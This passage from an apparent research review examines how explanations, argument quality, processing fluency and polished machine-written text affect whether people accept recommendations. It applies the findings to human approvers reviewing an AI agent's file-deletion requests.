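| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | Eiband and colleagues | Higher median on four of five statements | Higher median on one of five |
| Trust | Liu | Higher for human-written rules, not for learned ones, as *Beyond Satisfaction* describes it | Not covered in that description |
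| Trust (estimated accuracy) | Nourani and colleagues | Lower | Higher on one of two measures |
| Satisfaction | *Beyond Satisfaction* | No significant difference (practice session) | Equivalent (agent) |
| Satisfaction | Shymanski and colleagues, chess | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Acceptance | Eiband and colleagues | 4 of 10 against 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 in both groups |
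| Acceptance | Lai and Tan | Higher | Higher (78.7% against 73.4%) |
| Acceptance (agreement) | *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* | Lower | Higher |
| Acceptance (rated agreement) | Pias and colleagues | Lower for some personality types | Similar pattern for both |
| Performance | *Beyond Satisfaction* | No significant difference | Better |
| Performance | Shymanski and colleagues, chess | Better in practice, no significant difference in the test | Better in the test |

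In both studies that tested learning, people learned more from informative explanations than from empty ones. The results for trust and acceptance are mixed, and where a bad explanation did harm, people could usually see that it was poor. Neither study of satisfaction found the gain its researchers expected from an empty explanation.

### The empty explanation as a control

Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. An informative explanation differs from no explanation in two ways, since it adds a message and the message has content. The total effect is therefore a sum:

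(informative − none) = (empty − none) + (informative − empty)

The first term on the right is the effect of receiving something in the form of a reason, and the second is the effect of its content. For the errors in the Social Security test, the sum is −0.35 = 0.18 − 0.53. The content reduced the average error by about half a year, and comparing against no explanation would have made that reduction look about a third smaller. In the meal app, the difference in salad choices was entirely in the first term, although groups of ten are too small to measure either term well.

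The empty explanation is therefore the right control for a claim that an explanation's content matters. It also controls for side effects of the display. In the chess study, most of the screen blurred briefly whenever the agent gave an explanation. The blur may have annoyed or slowed players in both explanation groups, but it did not affect players who received no explanation.

The control explanation has to be empty without being visibly bad. In the study by Nourani and colleagues, students who saw meaningful boxes predicted more correct labels than those who saw meaningless ones. The group without boxes showed that this difference came from the harm done by the meaningless boxes. Without that group, the researchers might have concluded that good explanations make a system seem more accurate. *Beyond Satisfaction* likewise treats random, misleading and false explanations as generally unsuitable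 for a baseline. Researchers can include a group with no explanation to detect harm from the control, and can also ask other people beforehand whether the empty wording tells them anything new or makes the system look foolish.

An empty explanation should also contain no promise or claim to special authority unless the informative one does. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) tests a different kind of placebo, in which researchers tell people that an adaptive AI is supporting them, to find out whether the belief alone changes their expectations and performance. An empty explanation can't isolate the effect of that belief, so every group needs the same description of what the AI does.

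The meal, chess and Social Security studies could not have revealed overreliance with any control, because the salad in the meal study was neither a right nor a wrong choice and the agents in the other two always gave the correct answer.

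## When people notice whether a reason is good

In the copier study, an empty reason made people more likely to grant small favours but not large ones. Social psychologists soon developed two general theories of when people examine the reasons they hear. They were thinking of speeches and advertisements, so most of their experiments measure how much people agree with a proposal rather than whether they approve an action.

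In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, elaboration means thinking about the points that bear on an issue. People who do a lot of it follow the "central route" and agree or disagree according to the thoughts the arguments provoke. People who do little of it follow the "peripheral route" and rely on a cue, such as an expert's endorsement. The route people take depends on their motivation and ability to think about the issue. They are more motivated if they have a personal stake in it or a high need for cognition, which means they enjoy effortful thinking. Distraction and lack of knowledge reduce their ability.

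According to the model, thinking more about an argument makes people easier to persuade if the argument is strong and harder to persuade if it is weak. An experimenter can therefore detect thinking by giving some people strong arguments and others weak ones, then measuring how far apart their opinions end up. This gap resembles sensitivity (d′), but it reflects how well people tell strong arguments from weak ones rather than right recommendations from wrong ones.

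In Shelly Chaiken's similar heuristic-systematic model, systematic processing is close to the central route. Heuristic processing is narrower than the peripheral route because it covers only rules that people have learned from experience. *Access to attitude-relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) describes one such rule, "length implies strength". If strong messages have usually been longer and more detailed than weak ones, people may come to treat length as a sign of strength.

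In an experiment by Chaiken (1980), some participants had a stake in the topic because they expected to be interviewed about it later. They changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the speaker's likability made no difference. Participants without that stake were more persuaded by a likable speaker, and the number of arguments made no difference. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, pointed out that people can notice that a speaker has many arguments without weighing any of them, so both groups may have relied on a cue instead of judging the arguments.

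### The proposed exam

Petty and colleagues kept the number of arguments at eight and varied their quality. They played 145 University of Missouri students a recording proposing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. Half read that the change would come the following year, and half that it would come in ten years, after they had left.

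The strong version relied on data, such as evidence that these exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinions and examples, including a friend of the author's who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic post. Students also learned that the proposal came either from a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or from a class at a local high school. These were their average attitudes to the exam, on a standardized scale:

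| | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong arguments, commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

Students who heard no message averaged −0.18. Among those who might have to take the exam, average scores were about 1.1 points higher with strong arguments than with weak ones, but only 0.1 higher with the commission than with the school class. Among those who would have left, the difference was 0.3 for argument strength and 0.7 for the source.

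Each of the eight groups had only about 18 students, and the change in the effect of the source barely reached statistical significance. Students without a stake may also have given the arguments some weight. When they thought a school class had written the proposal, strong arguments did about half a point better than weak ones, although this gap was not significant.

The students with no stake remembered as many arguments as the others, so they had listened, but they apparently hadn't judged what they heard. Among all the students, remembering more arguments was unrelated to agreeing with the proposal. An approver who can repeat an AI agent's reason may therefore not have weighed it.

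In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found the same pattern with magazine advertisements that featured either sports celebrities, in place of the commission, or average citizens, in place of the school class.

In 1984 Petty and Cacioppo tested the number of arguments as a cue. They gave people three or nine strong or weak arguments for the exam, and again set the change for the next year or for ten years later. A Japanese summary, *petty cacioppo 特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, reports that people without a stake responded to the number of arguments rather than their quality, while people with a stake did the reverse. For people with a stake, extra arguments helped a strong case and hurt a weak one. If the same holds for approvers, adding weak reasons to a request would persuade those who aren't thinking about it but put off those who are.

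### Different kinds of stake

In *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, a meta-analysis of 38 studies, Johnson and Eagly (1989) argued that researchers had been using "involvement" for three different things: having a practical goal at stake, such as graduating; having lasting values at stake, as in a debate about abortion; and being concerned with the impression one will make on others. The table gives the difference in persuasion between more and less involved people, in standard deviations. A positive number means involvement made people easier to persuade.

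| What is at stake | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A goal of one's own | 0.31 | −0.26 |
| One's values | −0.28 | −0.58 |
| The impression one makes | −0.17 | −0.17 |

Only the first row fits the pattern Petty and Cacioppo predicted. People whose values were at stake resisted even strong arguments, though they resisted weak ones more. People concerned with the impression they made became slightly harder to persuade, whatever the quality of the arguments.

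The finding in the first row is also less certain than it looks. Johnson and Eagly noticed that the predicted pattern came from Petty, Cacioppo and a few others with ties to Ohio State University. In studies by other researchers, a personal stake had no detectable average effect with either strong or weak arguments. Differences in argument strength didn't explain this. The Ohio State group may have been better at making people feel they had a stake, or other researchers may have been more willing to publish weak results. Johnson and Eagly couldn't determine the cause, partly because 40% of these studies had not adequately checked whether participants felt involved.

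They also cautioned that they were not testing the elaboration likelihood model. They had measured the effect of involvement for each kind of argument, but Petty and Cacioppo thought it more important to measure the effect of argument quality at each level of involvement. Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis addresses the latter. According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, it covered 134 effects and broadly confirmed that argument quality matters more to people who process arguments carefully.

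### A failed replication and its sequel

The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from a dispute about need for cognition. In 1983 Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris reported that the difference between strong and weak arguments mattered more to people who enjoy thinking. *Many Labs 3* (2016) repeated this experiment and nine other known ones with 20 university participant pools and an online sample. According to *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, the 2,365 people tested in laboratories found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones, but need for cognition made no reliable difference.

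Even the first of those results was modest, although researchers had picked the arguments to be clearly good or clearly bad. The effect size was about d = 0.37, which means that a random person who read the strong arguments would find them more compelling than a random person found the weak ones about 60% of the time. If the quality of the arguments made no difference, that figure would be 50%.

Petty and Cacioppo replied that features of the new procedure could explain the failure. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) then tested some of those features and reported that a revised procedure produced the original effect while the *Many Labs 3* procedure did not. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) responded in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* by running both procedures again with 1,219 people at nine sites. The revised procedure produced the effect, but it was much smaller than Luttrell and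 colleagues had found and not detectably larger than with the *Many Labs 3* procedure (p = .135).

People who enjoy thinking probably respond more to the quality of arguments, but the difference accounts for only about 2% of the variation in attitudes. A study would need roughly 315 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The median study of personal stakes in Johnson and Eagly's analysis had 80 people. If the effect of a personal stake is similarly small, studies with 80 people would often miss it, which may be why different laboratories disagreed.

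Wegener and Fabrigar argue in *Holding replication studies to mainstream standards of evidence* (2018) that we learn little from a replication if its result has several possible explanations. For example, a questionnaire or set of arguments may work differently in a new population. That is a fair objection to the first failed replication, but a weaker one to the rejoinder, which compared the two procedures directly.

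### What makes an argument "strong"

Petty and Cacioppo chose their arguments by testing them on other students. They classed an argument as strong if it prompted mostly favourable thoughts and as weak if it prompted mostly counterarguments. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) describes an objection by the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe. If "strong" arguments failed to persuade careful thinkers, researchers would conclude that they had picked the wrong arguments, and the theory would survive. O'Keefe compared the finding that strong arguments persuade careful thinkers to the finding that bachelors are unmarried.

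He is right about people who think hard, because the pretest more or less guarantees that they will prefer the strong arguments. But people with no stake in the issue might have preferred the strong arguments just as much, and the pretest doesn't rule that out. The theory predicts that the gap between strong and weak arguments will shrink for these people, which an experiment can disprove. For this purpose the pretest only has to supply arguments that people will tell apart if they think about them. *The effects of structural and grammatical variables on persuasion* describes argument quality in this research as a convenient tool, with little theory of why some arguments persuade better than others.

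The objection is more serious for the conclusion that careful readers recognize *correct* reasons. A false explanation counts as strong if attentive students find it convincing, so careful reading helps an approver tell right recommendations from wrong ones only if the right ones tend to come with more convincing reasons.

*The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* reports that "strong" also mixes two properties. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, separate the desirability of a proposal's effects from their probability. "Deleting these files will halve our storage bill" describes a desirable effect. "Each file has a copy in the archive" makes it more probable that the deletion will do no harm. A pretest that records only whether people's thoughts are favourable can't distinguish a convincing reason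 from an attractive promise.

### When the consequences fall on someone else

Suppose an office administrator decides whether to approve deletions of the company engineers' files from the shared drive. He handles forty requests a day. One request would delete the only test records for a part still in use, and the agent's stated reason is "superseded by revision C".

It is doubtful that the administrator is motivated to judge whether the reason is good. The students in the exam experiments had a stake because the change would affect them, and none was deciding for someone else. A lost test record is a problem for the engineers rather than for him. If he is conscientious, his values may be at stake, but that kind of involvement made people resist good arguments as well as bad ones. The routine also makes it easy for him to follow a script.

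The administrator's lack of ability is the more serious problem. Wood and colleagues observe that people often detect differences in the quality of arguments only by carefully assessing whether the content is valid. The administrator doesn't know what revision C contains or which records it replaces, so he has nothing to check the reason against. The students needed no special knowledge to see that one friend's career is poor evidence for an exam, so giving them a stake could be enough. The people at the copier who refused large favours were in a similar position, because the inconvenience was their own and anyone can judge an excuse for going first.

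The company can restore his motivation by penalizing him for wrong deletions. He will then probably read the reasons more carefully and spot the ones a layman can fault, such as "because they are no longer needed". He may also ask an engineer, or look for revision C himself if that doesn't take too long.

If he does none of these things, the penalty can still make him more cautious. Take the approvers who saw no reason in the earlier invented example, and suppose their criterion rises from −0.29 to 0.20 while their sensitivity stays the same, meaning they get no better at telling right requests from wrong ones. They would then accept about 64% of the right requests instead of 80%, and 23% of the wrong ones instead of 40%. Wrong deletions would fall from 40 to 23, and needless refusals would rise from 60 to 109. That is an improvement if a wrong deletion does more than about three times as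 much harm as a needless refusal.

A higher penalty gives the administrator no information about whether revision C replaced the test records. If he wants to get the decision right but can't judge the reason, he has to rely on something else, such as the reason's length, its technical vocabulary or the agent's past record. Relying on the record may be sensible when the system is far more accurate than the person, as in Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews. Simply Psychology also covers a rival theory, the unimodel, which treats cues and arguments as the same kind of evidence. On that view, relying on a good record is a way of weighing evidence, though an overall record doesn't show which request is the mistake.

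He can't judge the reason unless the company gives him evidence he can assess. The company could instead send the request to an engineer, who would know what revision C replaced but might already have firm opinions about which records matter. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation, proposed that a personal stake leads people to weigh arguments without bias only when they know little about the topic, and found some support for this in two experiments.

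## Ease of reading as a sign of truth, and polished machine-written text

An approver who can't judge a reason on its merits may rely on how easy it is to read. Psychologists call the felt ease of reading or understanding something processing fluency. In a review of the field, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) distinguish the ease of making out words, which clear print improves, from the ease of understanding them, which plain wording improves.

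On the usual account, fluency affects belief in three steps. A reader finds a statement easy to process, often without noticing why. The reader then attributes this ease to the statement rather than to, say, the typeface. Finally, the reader takes the ease as a sign that the statement is familiar or true.

Some evidence suggests that people do feel the ease. Stump, Wüstenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The face of illusory truth*, recorded facial muscle activity in 75 people and found that repeated statements produced emotional reactions that predicted judgments of truth. The second step depends on people being more aware of their feelings than of what caused them, according to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*. If the cause is obvious, people may attribute the ease to it, and *The Trajectory of Truth* suggests that the effect should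 then weaken.

### Why ease can be good evidence

Relying on ease can be reasonable. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, note that fluency and truth often go together in the real world, so people learn to treat fluency as a sign of truth. A question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" has one right answer and many wrong ones. People who try to get it right will tend to agree, so a reader will usually see the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

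Suppose that half the statements a person reads are true, and that 60% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones feel familiar. Two thirds of the familiar statements are then true, so familiarity is a better guide to truth than a coin toss. A coherent argument is also easier to follow than an incoherent one, so ease of reading can come from a real merit.

Ease of reading stops being a sign of truth when something makes true and false statements equally easy to process. An advertiser who repeats a slogan does this, and so does software that tidies every sentence it produces. If ease still makes people readier to believe, it lowers their criterion for accepting a statement without improving their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell true statements from false ones.

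### Repetition

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked people to rate how certain they were that each of 60 plausible but obscure statements was true or false. People did this in three sessions, two weeks apart, and some statements appeared in every session. Over the sessions, they rated the repeated statements as more likely to be true, whether or not they were, while their ratings of the other statements didn't change. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

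The illusory truth effect has held up well, though it is smaller than the published results suggest. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with a total of 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.44. Strong arguments had about the same advantage over weak ones in *Many Labs 3*, although the two measures aren't directly comparable.

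The correction was necessary because an earlier review had found statistically significant results in 96% of studies of the effect, which is hard to believe unless some null results went unpublished. The size of the effect also varied widely between studies.

Giving the approver a stake in being right may not reduce this effect much. According to Ye and colleagues, it persists when researchers pay people for accuracy and when people already know the relevant facts. It does not occur reliably with extremely implausible statements, and asking people to judge whether a statement is true when they first see it can reduce the effect later.

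An AI agent might write "each file has a copy in the archive" in forty requests a day. The phrase would become easy to read, but each request would concern different files, so the approver wouldn't strictly be reading the same statement again. The referential theory, a rival to the fluency account, holds that repetition makes a statement more believable by strengthening links in memory between the things it mentions, and that the meaning has to stay the same. On that theory, repeating a stock phrase about new files might do little to make it more believable.

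### Colour, rhyme and long words

Repetition also affects memory, so a cleaner test of fluency uses statements that are easy to read for some other reason. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white background. Students judged statements true more often when the letters were blue or red, which are easy to read on white, than when they were green, yellow or light blue. The effect was about 0.13 standard deviations, roughly a third the size of the repetition effect.

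Even that may be too high. One explanation for the earlier results was that people notice ease when it surprises them, as when a clear statement follows several faint ones. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) tested this in two online experiments. People read high-contrast statements faster, so contrast did affect fluency, but neither contrast nor a surprising change in it affected judgments of truth. After combining their results with the published ones, they concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

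In *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, experimenters taught people that easy-to-read statements tend to be false. People learned this reversed rule less readily from repetition than from colour contrast, and a reversal learned from contrast didn't carry over to repeated statements. This suggests that repetition does more than make a sentence easy to read. A polished explanation that the approver has never seen before is more like a statement in clear print than a repeated one, so the effect of repetition, which is larger and better established, may not apply to it.

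Rhyme is closer to polish because it is a matter of wording. In *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) replaced the last word of sayings such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" with one that didn't rhyme, in this case "unmasks". The study used 30 rhyming sayings, all unfamiliar to the participants, according to The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth*. People judged the rhyming versions to be more accurate descriptions of human behaviour. The advantage shrank when the researchers cautioned people to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning, which is what we would expect if people had been mistaking the pleasure of the rhyme for truth. However, changing a word may also spoil a saying in ways unrelated to rhyme, and far fewer studies have tested rhyme than repetition.

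Daniel Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, found that needlessly long words made readers judge a writer less intelligent. If that holds for AI systems, an agent that pads its reasons with technical vocabulary could lose credibility. But the readers were judging the author, and people can believe a claim even if they find the writer pompous.

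### Hard-to-read fonts

Making text harder to read might make people think more carefully, if ease of reading makes them credulous. Adam Alter and colleagues (2007) gave 40 people three short problems, each with an appealing wrong answer. The forum post *Low legibility of Cognitive Reflection Test dramatically improves performance?* quotes Daniel Kahneman's account of the study, in which 90% of those who saw a normal font made at least one mistake, compared with 35% of those who saw a barely legible one. A company could have used this result to make its approvers more careful at no cost.

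The result didn't replicate. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. Across more than 7,000 people, the average score was 1.43 out of 3 with the easy font and 1.42 with the hard one, according to the Learning Scientists' *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving* (2016). Hard fonts slowed people down slightly, but Meyer and colleagues found no benefit under any conditions, including for people of higher or lower cognitive ability. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, also found no benefit, regardless of people's skill with numbers.

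This failure is evidence against one proposed remedy, not against the illusory truth effect. People can read more slowly without checking anything.

### When polish cost effort

Polish is different from ease of reading, since a polished scientific abstract can be hard to read and a rough note can be clear. Readers might still trust polished writing more because they infer that someone who took care over the wording probably took care over the work, and that inference can be sound.

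The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a signal is informative when sending it takes capable people less effort or money than it takes others, so that only capable people find it worth sending. A careful cover letter can show that an applicant is suited to a job because an unsuitable applicant would find it harder to write. If software can write such a letter for anyone in seconds, the letter no longer distinguishes suitable applicants from unsuitable ones.

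In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how the value of a tailored proposal changed after the release of ChatGPT. They studied Freelancer.com, where programmers bid for small coding jobs and attach a short proposal, and used a language model to score the proposals, mainly on how well each was tailored to the job. Before the release, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $25.67, when the average bid was about $149. In job postings from late March to July 2024, an improvement of one standard deviation was worth $14.85. Scores had also become more spread out, so the value of each additional point fell by a larger share, nearly two thirds.

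In the earlier period, workers who spent longer on a proposal tended to write a better one. Among later proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer tended to be worse. A proposal's score also stopped predicting whether a hired worker would complete the job successfully. Employers gave good proposals less weight than before, but they apparently still paid something for them, even though they no longer predicted good work.

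Galdin and Silbert found that before ChatGPT, employers paid for evidence that a worker had read the job description. They detected no willingness to pay for the generic qualities they scored, which included clear English, a professional tone, and relevant skills and experience. An approver who trusts a request because it mentions the right folder and project relies on a similar cue, and an AI agent can supply those details with almost no effort.

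Galdin and Silbert also used a model fitted to the earlier data to simulate a market in which written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for a similar change in science. They analysed 2.1 million preprints, papers posted before peer review, and used word patterns in the abstracts to identify those that a language model had probably helped to write. They measured complexity by the length of words and sentences, so a higher score means harder reading. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to appear in a journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI help, but less likely to if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions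 to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

The first of these findings fits poorly with a simple fluency account, because reviewers, if anything, favoured papers that were harder to read. They may have taken complexity as a sign of mastery, or good research may often be difficult to describe.

The reversal also has more than one explanation. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the detection method almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit the AI's text. A very complex abstract in the AI-assisted group may therefore come from an author who left most of the writing to the model and was careless in other ways. The study is correlational, and its data end in June 2024, before more capable reasoning models arrived. Still, it shows that a reviewer who treats sophisticated prose as a good sign will now often be wrong.

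### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether the length of an AI explanation affects how much people believe the answer. They showed 179 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

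People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with only the phrase, and more confident still when the explanations were long. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by the chance that a person rated a random right answer higher than a random wrong one, which would be 0.50 for someone guessing. It was 0.54 with long explanations (a d′ of about 0.14 on the bell-curve model) and 0.57 with only the phrase (about 0.25), and the statistical analysis moderately favoured no difference between the two. The models' internal probabilities scored much higher, at 0.75 to 0.78.

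Fluency doesn't explain this well, because a hundred words are not easier to read than nine. The result better fits the rule of thumb that length implies strength. Some of the increase may also come from receiving any reason at all, since the phrase alone contained none. Comparing short and long explanations avoids that problem, but the long ones also made additional points.

Participants knew little about the subjects of most of the answers, and they had to rate confidence rather than approve an action. They may have been unable to use an explanation's content, like the office administrator who doesn't know what revision C replaced.

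A smaller, more recent experiment found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some of the gain in confidence may have come from practice, since the explanations came second.

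### One request in three wordings

Suppose the agent tidying the shared drive wants to delete some files, and sends the approver this note:

> Delete 214 files, Harbour folder. Unopened since March 2023. All copied in archive. Frees 38 GB.

It could instead send a polished paragraph with the same content:

> I propose deleting 214 files from the Harbour folder. Nobody has opened any of them since March 2023, and the archive holds a copy of each one. Deleting them would free 38 GB.

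A third version might state the same facts in long sentences and formal vocabulary. The three cues predict different results:

| What approvers go by | Which version they should accept most |
| --- | --- |
| Ease of reading | The polished paragraph, if they find it easiest |
| Length | The formal version |
| Apparent effort | Either of the longer versions, unless approvers know that a machine can produce both at no cost |

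The experimenter would need to include requests where the claim about the archive is false. If approvers treat ease of reading as a sign of truth, they should accept more requests with the polished paragraph than with the note, whether or not the deletion is right. The difference should be larger for approvers who find the paragraph much easier to read than the note, and it should shrink if the experimenter points out that software has smoothed the wording.

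The fluency account is wrong for this kind of decision if approvers read the paragraph faster than the note and rate it as easier but accept it no more often, or if they prefer the formal version while finding it the hardest to read. If the paragraph raises acceptance of right requests but lowers acceptance of wrong ones, clear prose has helped approvers understand what to check, which is a good reason to use it.

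The effect of polish could easily be too small for most studies to find. Suppose polish makes every request look sounder by 0.13 standard deviations, the size of the original colour effect. Approvers who would otherwise accept 80% of right requests and 40% of wrong ones would then accept about 83% and 45%. An experimenter would need about 1,500 people per wording, each judging one wrong request, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase in wrong approvals.

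## Explanations that accompany wrong recommendations

Research on explaining AI output grew quickly after 2016. Many researchers hoped that people who could see why a system gave an answer would notice when the reasons were bad and reject the answer. If so, people would accept right recommendations about as often as before (H) and accept fewer wrong ones (F).

Some early demonstrations made it plausible that explanations help people notice when a model is wrong. Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, recall a classifier that identified wolves in photographs. People trusted it less once an explanation showed that it was responding to snow in the background. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, mention a pneumonia model that doctors could interpret. The doctors suspected a fault when they saw that it treated a history of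 asthma as lowering the risk of death.

Those people were inspecting a model whose faults were obvious once they could see them. An approver instead reviews one recommendation after another, and a wrong one may come with a reasonable explanation.

### Following a better judge

In early experiments, people made better decisions with explained advice than they did alone. Bansal and colleagues went back over these studies and found that the AI would have done better still without the people. These are three of their comparisons:

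| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with explained advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% right | 87.0% right | 74.6% right |
| Judging a person's income category | 65% right | 75% right | 73% right |
| Predicting house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

If the AI is a much better judge than the person, an explanation can raise accuracy just by persuading the person to follow the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the hotel-review experiment, in which even random highlighting raised acceptance, and found that always accepting the classifier's verdict would have beaten the participants in every condition. Knowing exactly when to overrule the classifier would have added very little accuracy beyond that, so an experiment like this one has almost no room to show that explanations help people catch errors.

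The house-price experiment, which Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, examined whether people noticed a model's mistakes. Some participants could see how the model reached its predictions and others could not. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports that those who could were worse at detecting its mistakes, probably because they had too much information to take in. Sadeghi and colleagues interpret the experiment as showing overreliance.

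A detailed explanation can lead people to accept more wrong advice in two ways. If the detail overwhelms them, they lose sensitivity (d′) and accept more wrong advice and less right advice. If it reassures them, they lower their criterion (c) and accept more of both. Only reassurance fits the idea that a reason raises acceptance whether or not the recommendation is right.

### When people and AI are about equally accurate

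Bansal and colleagues designed their experiment, posted in 2020 and published in 2021, to give people a real chance of improving on the AI. They recruited 1,626 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, some judged 50 book reviews the same way, and the rest answered 20 multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test.

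The researchers chose the items so that the AI would be about as accurate as an unaided person. It was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, people working without the AI had scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT. People judging reviews earned five cents for each correct decision, plus a bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they couldn't reach by accepting every AI recommendation.

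Each condition had about 100 participants. One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's answer and its confidence, such as 62.7%. Everyone else saw the answer, the confidence and one of these explanations:

- the words that most supported the AI's answer, highlighted in the review
- those words, plus the words that most supported the opposite answer
- an adaptive version, which highlighted the opposing words only when the AI's confidence was low
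- the adaptive version with phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand

For the LSAT, the explanations were one- or two-sentence arguments for an answer. The researchers could not find an automated method that produced reasonable ones, so they condensed a preparation book's explanations for the right answers and wrote their own for the wrong ones. Participants who received wrong advice therefore read an argument written by a person to make it sound right.

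People who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better on all three tasks than people or the AI did alone. For the beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI. None of the explanations added a significant improvement. When the words behind the AI's answer were also highlighted, accuracy on the beer reviews was 88% (p = .24).

Although the overall result did not show it, explaining only the AI's answer in the beer review and LSAT tasks made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A pilot study with 150 people had found the same pattern for beer reviews. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations make people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it is correct.

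That conclusion rests on two of the three tasks and doesn't fit the third, the book reviews. When the AI was wrong about a book review, the same kind of explanation made people about 5% more accurate than confidence alone did. The researchers suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to people, who then learned to distrust the AI. But elsewhere they write that people and the AI tended to make the same mistakes on book reviews, which would make the AI's errors harder to catch, so the exception has no good explanation.

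### How accuracy can hide overreliance

The paper shows the split between right and wrong advice in a chart and does not print the rates, so it isn't possible to calculate d′ and c exactly. But the overall accuracy constrains what they could have been. On a yes-or-no task, a person is right after accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice. If p is the share of advice that is right, then:

accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

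For the reviews, p was 0.84, so a one-percentage-point rise in H offsets a rise of about five points in F.

Suppose that people who saw only the AI's confidence accepted 95% of its right verdicts and 43% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy would be 89%, as it was for the beer reviews. Now suppose that an explanation raised these rates to 97% and 53%. Accuracy would still be 89%, and d′ would still be about 1.8, but c would fall from −0.73 to −0.98. The explanation would have led people to accept ten more of every hundred mistakes without any visible effect on the total. (These rates are invented, and many other pairs would give the same accuracy.)

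When the advice is better, a small rise in H, the acceptance rate for right recommendations, can offset an even larger rise in F, the acceptance rate for wrong ones. If 95% of an AI agent's requests are right, one more point of H offsets 19 more points of F in overall accuracy. A company that tracks only the share of right decisions could easily miss a large increase in overreliance. For the same reason, a study that finds "no effect on accuracy" has not shown that the explanations were harmless.

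### What people did with the explanations

Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI's information and classified about 400 of the answers. Only 5% described using an explanation to check the AI's reasoning, which was the intended purpose of the explanations. Another 9% said an explanation helped them read faster. One in eight said they went with the AI when they couldn't decide.

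Among people who judged beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked explanations said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. On the LSAT, the figures were 63% with the adaptive explanations and 45% with confidence alone. The explanations did not make people significantly more accurate on either task.

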